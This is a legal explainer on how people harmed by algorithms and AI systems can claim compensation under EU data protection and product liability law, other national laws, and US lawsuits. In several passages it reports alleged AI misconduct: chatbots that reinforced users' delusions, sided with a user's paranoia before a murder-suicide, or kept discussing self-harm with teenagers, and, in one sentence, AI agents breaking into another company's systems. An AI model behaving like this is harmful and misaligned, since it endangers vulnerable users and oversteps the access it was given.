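The CJEU applied these rules on proof in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), after hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. It held that the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate and could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the damage. A week later, in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (C-667/21), the Court confirmed that liability depends on fault but that the law presumes the controller's fault, which is much easier for a claimant than ordinary fault-based liability.

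Someone harmed by an algorithm will probably find causation the hardest element to prove, because the damage must result from the breach itself. Suppose a bank breached Article 22 by letting software refuse a loan without human involvement. The applicant lost money because of that breach only if a human would have approved the loan. She has a stronger claim if the breach was a false debt in her file and she can show that the bank would have lent to her without it.

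If she can prove the link, she can recover the extra cost of the loan under Article 82 of the GDPR, even though it is pure economic loss. Unlike much of ordinary civil law, Article 82 covers material damage without requiring injury to a person or property, and the GDPR's preamble lists financial loss as an example.

#### Distress, fear and loss of control

Many people who have been wrongly scored or profiled suffer no financial loss. In the leading case on non-material damage, *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to infer which political parties people were likely to favour. The company linked one man to a party he did not support, and he claimed €1,000 for the upset and sense of exposure, although it had not passed the inference on. The CJEU held that a breach does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, so he had to show actual damage.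 But it held that national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness.

Later judgments have widened what counts as damage. In the Bulgarian case, the Court accepted that a well-founded fear of future misuse can be damage. In *Quirin Privatbank*, a bank employee had disclosed a job applicant's salary negotiations to a third person. According to heise online's *Job application data breach*, the applicant felt humiliated and worried that former or potential employers would hear of the negotiations. The Court held that negative feelings such as worry or annoyance can qualify as damage if the person proves both the feelings and their adverse consequences.

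In *Brillen Rottler* the Court added that uncertainty about whether a company has processed a person's data can also count as damage, and that Article 82 covers damage that results solely from a refusal of access. A bank that ignores the applicant's request for her data could therefore owe her compensation even if its original decision was lawful. She would still have to prove the damage, and she would get nothing if her own conduct was the determining cause of it.

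#### How much courts award

National courts set the amount of compensation. The CJEU requires it to cover the damage in full, with nothing added to punish or deter. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that a court may not reduce the amount because the claimant has also won an order forbidding the company to repeat the violation. The company's degree of fault also does not affect the amount.

Most sums for non-material damage are small:

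| Case | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Bindl v Commission* (T-354/22, EU General Court, January 2025) | A European Commission website caused the transfer of a visitor's IP address to Meta in the United States | €400 |
| Facebook scraping case (German Federal Court of Justice, November 2024) | Strangers harvested a user's data and published it | About €100 suggested for loss of control alone |
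| SCHUFA entry case (German Federal Court of Justice, January 2025) | A phone company reported a disputed debt to SCHUFA | €500, where the customer had sought €6,000 |

The €400 in *Bindl* came under a parallel regulation that binds EU institutions, but the right to compensation is very similar. The SCHUFA entry is closest to the mortgage example, and €500 would pay for only a few hours of a lawyer's time. These figures are for non-material damage only. An applicant who can document the extra interest on a 25-year mortgage could recover far more.

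A claimant may receive an apology instead of money. Latvia's consumer protection agency published a video in which a character imitated a well-known motoring journalist without his consent. The Latvian appeal court ordered an apology but refused financial compensation. In the resulting case (C-507/23, 2024), the CJEU held that an apology can be adequate compensation for non-material damage if national law provides for it and it fully makes good the damage. Human rights law classes an apology as satisfaction rather than compensation, so the Court has allowed one form of reparation to replace another. Some people would prefer a public apology to €400, but under this ruling a court could order only an apology for someone who would prefer the money.

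### Could Article 82 pay for therapy?

Compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR could in principle cover the cost of therapy. That cost is material damage if the breach made the therapy necessary, and under the GDPR's preamble, people should receive "full and effective compensation". Reimbursement is consistent with the purely compensatory role of Article 82 because it only makes good a loss. In *Scalable Capital* (C-182/22 and C-189/22, 2024), which concerned data stolen from an investment app, the CJEU also rejected the idea that harm from a data breach is by its nature less serious than a physical injury.

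Such a claim succeeded in the English case *Grinyer v Plymouth Hospitals NHS Trust* (2012). A nurse looked at her partner's medical records without permission, which made his existing mental illness worse. Under the data protection statute of the time, he received £12,500 for the deterioration and £4,800 for lost earnings. These sums are many times larger than the awards for worry or loss of control, because he could prove an illness and its effects.

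Causation is a bigger problem. The mother in the welfare example would have to show that the agency breached the GDPR, for example by using inaccurate data, that the breach led to the false flag, and that the flag and its consequences caused her depression. Her medical records and the timing would support her claim, but the agency could point to the loss of her job or to earlier episodes. The man whose delusions a chatbot reinforced for weeks has a weaker claim. The company may have processed information about his mental health unlawfully, but his illness got worse because of the chatbot's replies. Unless he can connect the replies to a particular breach of data protection rules, he cannot get compensation under Article 82, however badly the company designed its product.

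Whether a person can claim compensation for future treatment depends largely on national law. In the Facebook scraping case, the German Federal Court of Justice allowed the user to seek a declaration that the company must pay for damage that appears later. Such a declaration could suit someone who does not yet know how much therapy they will need, because it avoids fixing one sum at the outset. They would still have to pay for the treatment, or find an insurer who will, and then prove each time that the breach made it necessary.

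Article 82 is further from rehabilitation in the human rights sense, because nothing in the GDPR expressly obliges a controller to arrange care. The Latvian ruling leaves some room to argue that care, like an apology, could count as compensation where national law provides for it. But the CJEU has not decided that question, and a national court would need a basis in its own law to order care.

### What the digital omnibus would change

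A proposal to amend the GDPR, the companion to the Digital Omnibus on AI that amended the AI Act in July 2026, is not yet law. The European Commission published it in November 2025, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its position in February and can then start negotiating with the member states.

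One of the Commission's proposals was to let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposals to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that an employer could refuse a request from a worker gathering evidence for an employment dispute, and that workers might need legal help just to obtain information their employer already had.

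The EU's data protection authorities also objected. The joint opinion of the board of national authorities and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) supported clearer rules on abuse but rejected a person's purpose as the test. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, moved closer to *Brillen Rottler* by requiring the company to show an abusive intention. But its examples of abuse include requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure. A bank could try to stretch that wording to cover an applicant who wants evidence for her lawsuit, although collecting evidence is an ordinary part of a fair trial.

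The other change concerns automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's version of Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle. The member states' position shifted between drafts. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's June draft again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but loosens the test for when such a decision is "necessary" for a contract.

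That test could matter more than the wording of the prohibition. At present, if a company says it needs automation to perform a contract, the applicant can reply that a human could have done the job equally well. Under the Commission's proposal, that reply would not by itself defeat the company's argument. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec think this would have strengthened Uber's position against the drivers whose accounts it deactivated. The proposal would also affect damages, because a decision that falls within an exception does not infringe Article 22, and Article 82 requires an infringement. The applicant would then need a different breach, such as a false entry in her file.

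### Data protection claims outside the EU

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, when the relevant provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect, companies can generally make significant decisions by solely automated means. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. People in the UK therefore keep the right to human review, but can less often argue that automating the decision was unlawful.

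UK law on data protection damages has moved closer to the CJEU's approach. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator had posted the benefit statements of more than 750 police officers to out-of-date addresses. The High Court struck out all but 14 of the claims because the other officers could not show that anyone had opened their envelopes. The Court of Appeal reversed this in August 2025. It held that claimants do not have to prove that a third party read their data or that their harm reached a threshold of seriousness. Fear of misuse can be enough, but only if it is objectively well founded.

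Under Article 69 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company whose processing of personal information causes harm must pay damages unless it proves that it was not at fault. A court can base the amount on the person's loss or the company's gain, which helps when the loss is hard to measure. Article 24 forbids using automated decisions to give people unreasonably different prices or other terms. People can also demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. Compensation for distress is harder to get than in the EU, because China's Civil Code generally requires *serious* mental harm.

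Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, gives people the right to a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including credit decisions. Congress wanted a human to carry out the review, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019, so a company can argue that a second automated check is enough. Article 42 requires companies to repair material and moral damage, whether individual or collective, and lets a judge reverse the burden of proof if the claim is plausible or the person would struggle to produce evidence. In 2023 a panel of the Superior Court of Justice held that a leak of ordinary personal data does not entitle people to moral damages unless they prove harm.

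Brazilian courts had gone further on credit scoring before the LGPD existed. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice held that scoring is lawful, but that a consumer can claim moral damages if a business wrongly refuses credit because of incorrect or outdated data. The lender, the database operator and the source of the data share strict liability. The mortgage applicant would probably do better under this rule than under Article 82 of the GDPR, because she could sue any of them without finding out where the error began.

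India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 provides no compensation to individuals. A Data Protection Board can fine a company up to 2.5 billion rupees (a little under $30 million), but the money goes to the government. The Act also repeals an older provision that entitled people to compensation when a company's negligent security exposed their sensitive data. The government has scheduled that repeal and most of the new duties for May 2027. Individuals will be able to demand correction of their data and complain to the Board, but the Board can fine them up to 10,000 rupees for a false or frivolous complaint.

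The Act has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, but it requires companies and agencies to ensure that the data they use to make decisions about people is accurate and complete. Data errors have been serious in India. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) describes a system in Telangana that matched records on 30 million residents and led to the cancellation of 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019. Research on Indian welfare systems found that false matches were concentrated among people with common names, inconsistent spellings or incomplete records. A family that loses its food card to such an error could ask for a correction under the Act, but would have to seek compensation for the months without food under other law, such as through a constitutional claim against the state.

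## What does European product liability law compensate?

For the man whose delusions a chatbot reinforced, product liability law is a better fit than the GDPR. He would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and made him ill, but not that the company was careless or mishandled his data.

A 1985 directive made manufacturers in the EU strictly liable for defective products, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853), adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union in 2024, replaces the old law and expressly covers software and AI. It compensates only a short list of harms, which does not include money lost through a wrong decision.

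Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. The original text said "after 9 December", but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the EU has since corrected the date.

That cut-off is hard to apply to AI because companies keep changing systems they have already released. If an update or a system's own learning substantially modifies the system, the law treats it as a new product from then on. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Replacing the model behind a chatbot launched in 2025 might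 qualify, but fixing a minor bug would not. Someone injured in 2027 may therefore have to find out which version they were using and when the company released it.

### Which AI systems count as products

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers. A free chatbot counts too, if a company supplies it in the course of business. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A developer loses this exemption by charging for the software, or by taking users' personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for that software's defects.

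Information is not a product under European product liability law, and a chatbot company may try to use that exclusion. In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), a reader of an Austrian newspaper followed a printed health tip, left grated horseradish on her foot for hours and suffered a skin reaction. The CJEU held that the newspaper was not a defective product merely because its advice was wrong. A company could argue that its chatbot's dangerous advice is also only information. The user could answer that a newspaper reproduces what an author wrote, while a chatbot generates each reply as it runs, and that legislators described software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The law's wording does not settle the matter, but the user's argument seems stronger, especially where the harm came from the chatbot's behaviour over several weeks and not from one false statement.

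### Who has to pay

Suppose the man was using a mental health app that a Spanish company sells under its own name and that runs on a US developer's language model. The Spanish company counts as the manufacturer, even if it paid someone else to design the app. The developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the app defective. If both are liable, the man can claim the whole sum from either company and leave them to divide the cost. Neither can use its terms of service to limit what it owes him.

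If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor can become liable if the claimant cannot identify any responsible company in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same applies to some online marketplaces. Denmark's draft law would make distributors liable for damage unless they prove that they were not at fault, according to the lawyers Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

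An organisation that only uses an AI system is not liable under the directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser is responsible for mistakes in the letters under other laws, but using the software does not make her its manufacturer. A clinic that uses a diagnostic tool is in the same position, unless it presents the tool as its own or substantially modifies it. This matters because the organisation using the system is often the only one the injured person has dealt with.

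### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires, whatever the particular user expected. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the needs of the intended users and any use that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe, so the app company could not avoid liability just by telling users that the chatbot is not a therapist.

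The court must also consider how any ability to learn after sale affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The court ordinarily judges safety as of the day the product reached the market, but if the manufacturer still controls the product, the court judges safety as of the day that control ends. Being able to send updates counts as control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore remains responsible for the chatbot's safety long after launch.

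Ordinary errors are harder to classify. A tool that looks for cancer on scans will miss some tumours, as radiologists do, and the directive sets no acceptable error rate. A court could compare the tool with doctors, with competing tools or with the accuracy its manufacturer advertised, which may give different answers. A tool that misses fewer tumours than the average radiologist might still miss one that any radiologist would have seen. A better tool coming onto the market does not in itself prove that the old one was defective.

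### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A claimant who has sued and made a plausible case can get a court order requiring the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

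Member states differ on how far disclosure orders go. Legislators intended disclosure to include new documents that a company has to compile from its existing records. Denmark's draft expressly allows this, as Freeman and colleagues report, while Finland's limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for disobeying them. A company can also seek evidence from the claimant, so a man who sues over a psychotic episode may have to hand over his psychiatric records.

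In five situations the court must presume part of the claimant's case, and the company then has to disprove it:

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as required | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The defect |
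| The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption will probably help most in AI cases. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of technical complexity. Claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works or why it is hard to understand. They need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage, whereas many national courts would otherwise require a high degree of probability. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

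It could still be difficult to show that the chatbot likely caused the man's mental illness, which may have other causes. A complete record of the conversations would help him more than technical evidence about the model, particularly if the record shows the chatbot endorsing beliefs he had first raised with some doubt.

The presumption based on safety rules depends partly on the AI Act. If a court accepts that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are mandatory safety rules, a breach could establish a defect. However, those requirements do not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until December 2027, and they may never apply to a general chatbot.

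### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as hacking the system, is also no defence. The manufacturer may owe less, or nothing, if the injured person was at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update.

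Under the most contested defence, development risk, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. Companies may try this defence often, because even developers cannot fully explain how their AI models behave. It should not succeed for well-known problems, such as chatbots agreeing with users too readily, which researchers have repeatedly described. A company also has to keep up with new research for as long as it controls the product.

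Member states may, within limits, exclude the development risk defence. Finland has never had it and does not plan to introduce it, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several other countries are keeping it. The same injury from the same chatbot could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

An injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, unless the person has already started proceedings. A substantial modification, unlike an ordinary update, restarts the ten-year period.

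### The closed list of damage

The directive covers only these types of damage:

- **Death and personal injury**, including medically recognised damage to psychological health.
- **Damage to property**, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses only for work.
- **Destruction or corruption of data**, unless the person uses the data for professional purposes.

Only individuals can claim, but they need not have bought or used the product. If a car hits a pedestrian because its driver-assistance system failed, the pedestrian has the same rights as the driver. The old law excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new one covers any amount.

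According to the preamble, psychological harm is compensated only if it is medically certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Depression or psychosis would qualify, but a few weeks of worry would not. Worry can, however, be enough for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. Freeman and colleagues point out that the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition, which might allow claims for milder harm.

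Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough on their own for a claim under the directive. The woman whose bank refused her a mortgage therefore cannot use it against the maker of the scoring system. An older applicant whom a hiring tool ranked lower cannot use it either, though equality law may help. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives a newer example, the AI agent that carries out transactions for its user. In October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. A company that sells such an agent in the EU would not be strictly liable if a defect emptied the customer's account, although it would be if the defect destroyed the customer's family photographs.

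The words "by themselves" leave some room for argument. The mother became depressed after losing her childcare benefit to a false fraud flag, and depression is on the list. She could argue that the flagging model was defective and injured her health, and that the agency's part in the decision does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer would answer that defectiveness is about safety, and that nobody expects a fraud model to protect people's mental health. A court might well agree, since otherwise almost any serious financial error could become a product liability case once the victim fell ill.

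### What the directive means for long-term care

For injuries on the list, member states must ensure compensation for all *material* losses. If the man needs ten years of therapy and medication and can work only part-time, his treatment costs and lost earnings are material losses. The manufacturer owes compensation for pain and suffering only as far as national law allows it. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's draft allows it under general civil law.

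The directive therefore provides a firmer basis for claiming the cost of care than for claiming compensation for suffering. A retired woman who gets free public treatment has no lost wages and few bills, so she might receive very little compensation in a country where awards for suffering are low, even if she was as badly injured as the man.

The new directive also forbids countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. The 1985 directive allowed such caps, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. A defective chatbot with millions of users could injure enough people for their claims to exceed that amount, particularly if many of them needed care for years.

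But the directive provides only money and, like the GDPR, does not oblige anyone to arrange care. National law determines how to calculate the cost of future care and whether the company pays it at once or in instalments. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), relies on existing Civil Code rules for this, including those on regular payments. National law also determines whether the man can claim more compensation if he sues within ten years and relapses in the twelfth year.

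In practice, a public health system or insurer may pay for much of the treatment. The directive allows an insurer that has taken over the injured person's claim to recover the money from the manufacturer. This moves the cost to the manufacturer without making the patient wait for the lawsuit, but the patient receives only the care the health system offers, after the usual wait.

If the manufacturer is insolvent or a claim fails because nobody is liable, member states may use or create compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money. Such a scheme could pay for care over many years, but the directive does not require any country to set one up.

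### Progress in the member states

In August 2026 Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed the necessary laws. Another twelve countries had drafts, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a ministry draft had ended on 12 November.

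In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant against a private company generally has to rely on existing national law, as under the Platform Work Directive. Courts must interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as the national wording allows. They might be able to treat software as a product where the national definition is vague, but they are less likely to be able to add a missing presumption or a new category of damage.

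### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the same day it proposed the new product liability rules, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. The directive concerned fault-based claims under national law and could have helped people whose losses are not on the product liability list. It also covered claims against deployers, such as the bank that refused the mortgage, and companies could have used it as claimants.

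The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove in two ways:

- **Disclosure:** a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, even before a lawsuit, if the injured person had already asked for the evidence without success. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.
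- **Causation:** a court could have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant would first have had to establish the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

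The mortgage applicant could have used these rules to obtain evidence from the bank and the software company. If the bank had fed the system irrelevant data in breach of the AI Act, the court could have presumed that this caused her low score. She would still have needed a national law that compensates pure economic loss, which German law, for example, does only in limited circumstances. The proposal would therefore have made some claims much easier to prove, but it would not have helped people whose type of loss national law excludes.

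The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also links the withdrawal to the Commission's efforts to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

### The dispute over a successor

The European Parliament took up the question again on 22 October 2026, in a debate about a global framework for AI. The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, for which nobody hesitates to hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing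 of AI.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the omnibus that amended the AI Act, opposed new legislation. She argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules, parts of which do not yet apply. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before. The division does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, was among those who had spoken of gaps in the legislation.

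Kokalari's argument is reasonable when applied to preventing harm, since legislators can hardly judge rules that have not yet taken effect. It is weaker on compensation, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, however well regulators enforce it. Opponents of a new law have a better argument in the Product Liability Directive. It already makes AI companies strictly liable for physical and psychological injuries, but courts have not yet tested it. Adding a second set of liability rules now could burden small companies before anyone knows how well the first works.

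The directive already covers an AI product that injures someone at home, so van Sparrentak's phone charger is not the best example of what is missing. Her point about testing is stronger. According to Stanciuc, agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company. A manufacturer also has a defence if it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The 2022 text covered claims by companies, so reviving it would help with some of this, but a victim would still have to prove fault. Strict liability for harm during testing would require a new proposal.

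## What can an injured person recover in the United States?

An injured person in the United States can recover money for medical care, lost earnings and suffering, sometimes in very large amounts, but only if an older law covers the injury. Congress has passed no general statute on compensation for AI harm. Most claims rest on state law, so people with the same injury may have different rights in different states. In serious cases a jury can add punitive damages to punish the defendant, which the GDPR does not allow.

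### How lawyers build a claim

Lawyers usually combine several types of claim in one lawsuit, because each has its own requirements and pays for different things.

| Type of claim | What the claimant has to prove | What the claimant can usually recover |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury | Past and future medical costs, lost earnings, pain and suffering |
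| Strict product liability | A defect in the product's design or warnings caused the injury | The same, without proof of carelessness |
| Consumer protection statute | The company used an unfair or deceptive business practice | A refund or limited damages, and an order to stop |
| Wrongful death | A wrongful act caused a relative's death | Funeral costs, lost financial support and companionship |
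| Survival action | The person who died would have had a claim | That person's own losses before death |

The closest thing to rehabilitation in the United States is money for future medical costs. In a serious case, a specialist lists the treatment the person is likely to need for life, with prices, and the jury uses the list to decide the amount. The man whose delusions a chatbot reinforced could claim the cost of years of therapy this way. If he was already ill, the company would still owe him for making the illness worse. He would ordinarily receive the money as a single payment.

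Negligence and product liability mainly protect people from physical injury. Many states restrict claims for distress alone, and most allow claims for pure economic loss only in limited circumstances. The woman whose bank refused her a mortgage therefore needs a statute written for her kind of problem.

### Credit reports and other files

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the statute most likely to help her. If the bank refused her because of a credit report, it must tell her so, name the agency that supplied the report, and disclose any score it used and the main factors behind it. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute the false debt. The agency must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify, even if she cannot prove that she never owed the money.

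If the agency was negligent, she can recover her lawyer's fees and her actual losses, which many courts take to include distress. If it broke the law knowingly or recklessly, she can choose to claim between $100 and $1,000 instead of proving a loss, and the court can add punitive damages. As under the GDPR, correcting the file does not require the bank to reconsider the mortgage. The Act also generally does not cover scores that a bank calculates only from its own dealings with a customer.

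The Supreme Court narrowed these claims in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had used software that compared customers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The software wrongly flagged thousands of people, and a car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez. A jury awarded a group of 8,185 people more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages for the false flag in federal court. It reasoned that the others had suffered no concrete harm because nobody else had seen the false entry.

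Lawyers are trying to extend the Act to newer kinds of scoring. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, which sells AI hiring software, arguing that its assessments of candidates are consumer reports. If they are right, rejected applicants could demand to see their assessments and dispute errors.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major test of product liability for a chatbot concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. For ten months he used Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play fictional characters and real people, and became deeply attached to one of the chatbots. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, seeking damages and changes to the app.

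In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the companies argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. It treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from design defects, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from the ideas or expressions in the conversations. It also said it was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

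This distinction between design and content is useful to claimants but hard to apply, because a chatbot harms people through words. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A company could reply that the same is true of any badly edited book. The judge also ruled before any evidence was presented, assuming that Garcia's allegations were true, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

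The court dismissed one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress on her, because such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact and the companies had directed their conduct at her son, not at her. It allowed her claims for negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment to proceed.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury heard the claims. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available, so it is not publicly known whether any of the money is for counselling or other support.

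The settlement also meant that no appeal court reviewed the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman had warned that early victories like this might either give claimants false hope or lead to lawsuits that "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". So far there is little evidence that lawsuits are having that effect on the industry.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

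Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI removed a rule that ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, and instructed the chatbot never to quit such conversations. It also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended the conversations.

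The parents also allege that ChatGPT automatically cut off requests for copyrighted material. Claimants in design cases often have to show that a safer design was feasible, and this allegation supports that claim. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that proving this may be difficult for AI, since developers cannot trace a particular reply to specific programming. The Raines' argument avoids the problem because a rule that ends a conversation can work even if nobody understands how the model chose its words.

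OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT in court filings as a "software-based service".

The Raines ask for:

- **Adam's own losses:** his pain and suffering and his financial losses before he died.
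- **Their losses as parents:** funeral costs, the support he would have given them, and the loss of his companionship.
- **Punitive damages** and a refund of his ChatGPT subscription.
- **An injunction**, meaning a court order, that would require age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, alerts to parents and quarterly independent audits.

In reparation terms, the plaintiffs seek compensation, a little restitution and extensive guarantees of non-repetition. They do not ask for treatment or counselling, for themselves or for other users. California law partly explains this, because it excludes a family's grief from wrongful death damages.

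In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with eleven others for joint handling, over the Raines' objection. The order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

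#### Survivors

Survivors may have the best chance of recovering money for treatment because they can claim for future care. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, filed suits in October for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who it says are recovering from psychosis that ChatGPT induced. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another survivor seeks damages and safeguards for other users. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

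#### Harm to people who were not users

The California cases also include claims for people harmed by a user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of her estate sued in California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. A federal judge let the second case continue alongside the first, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

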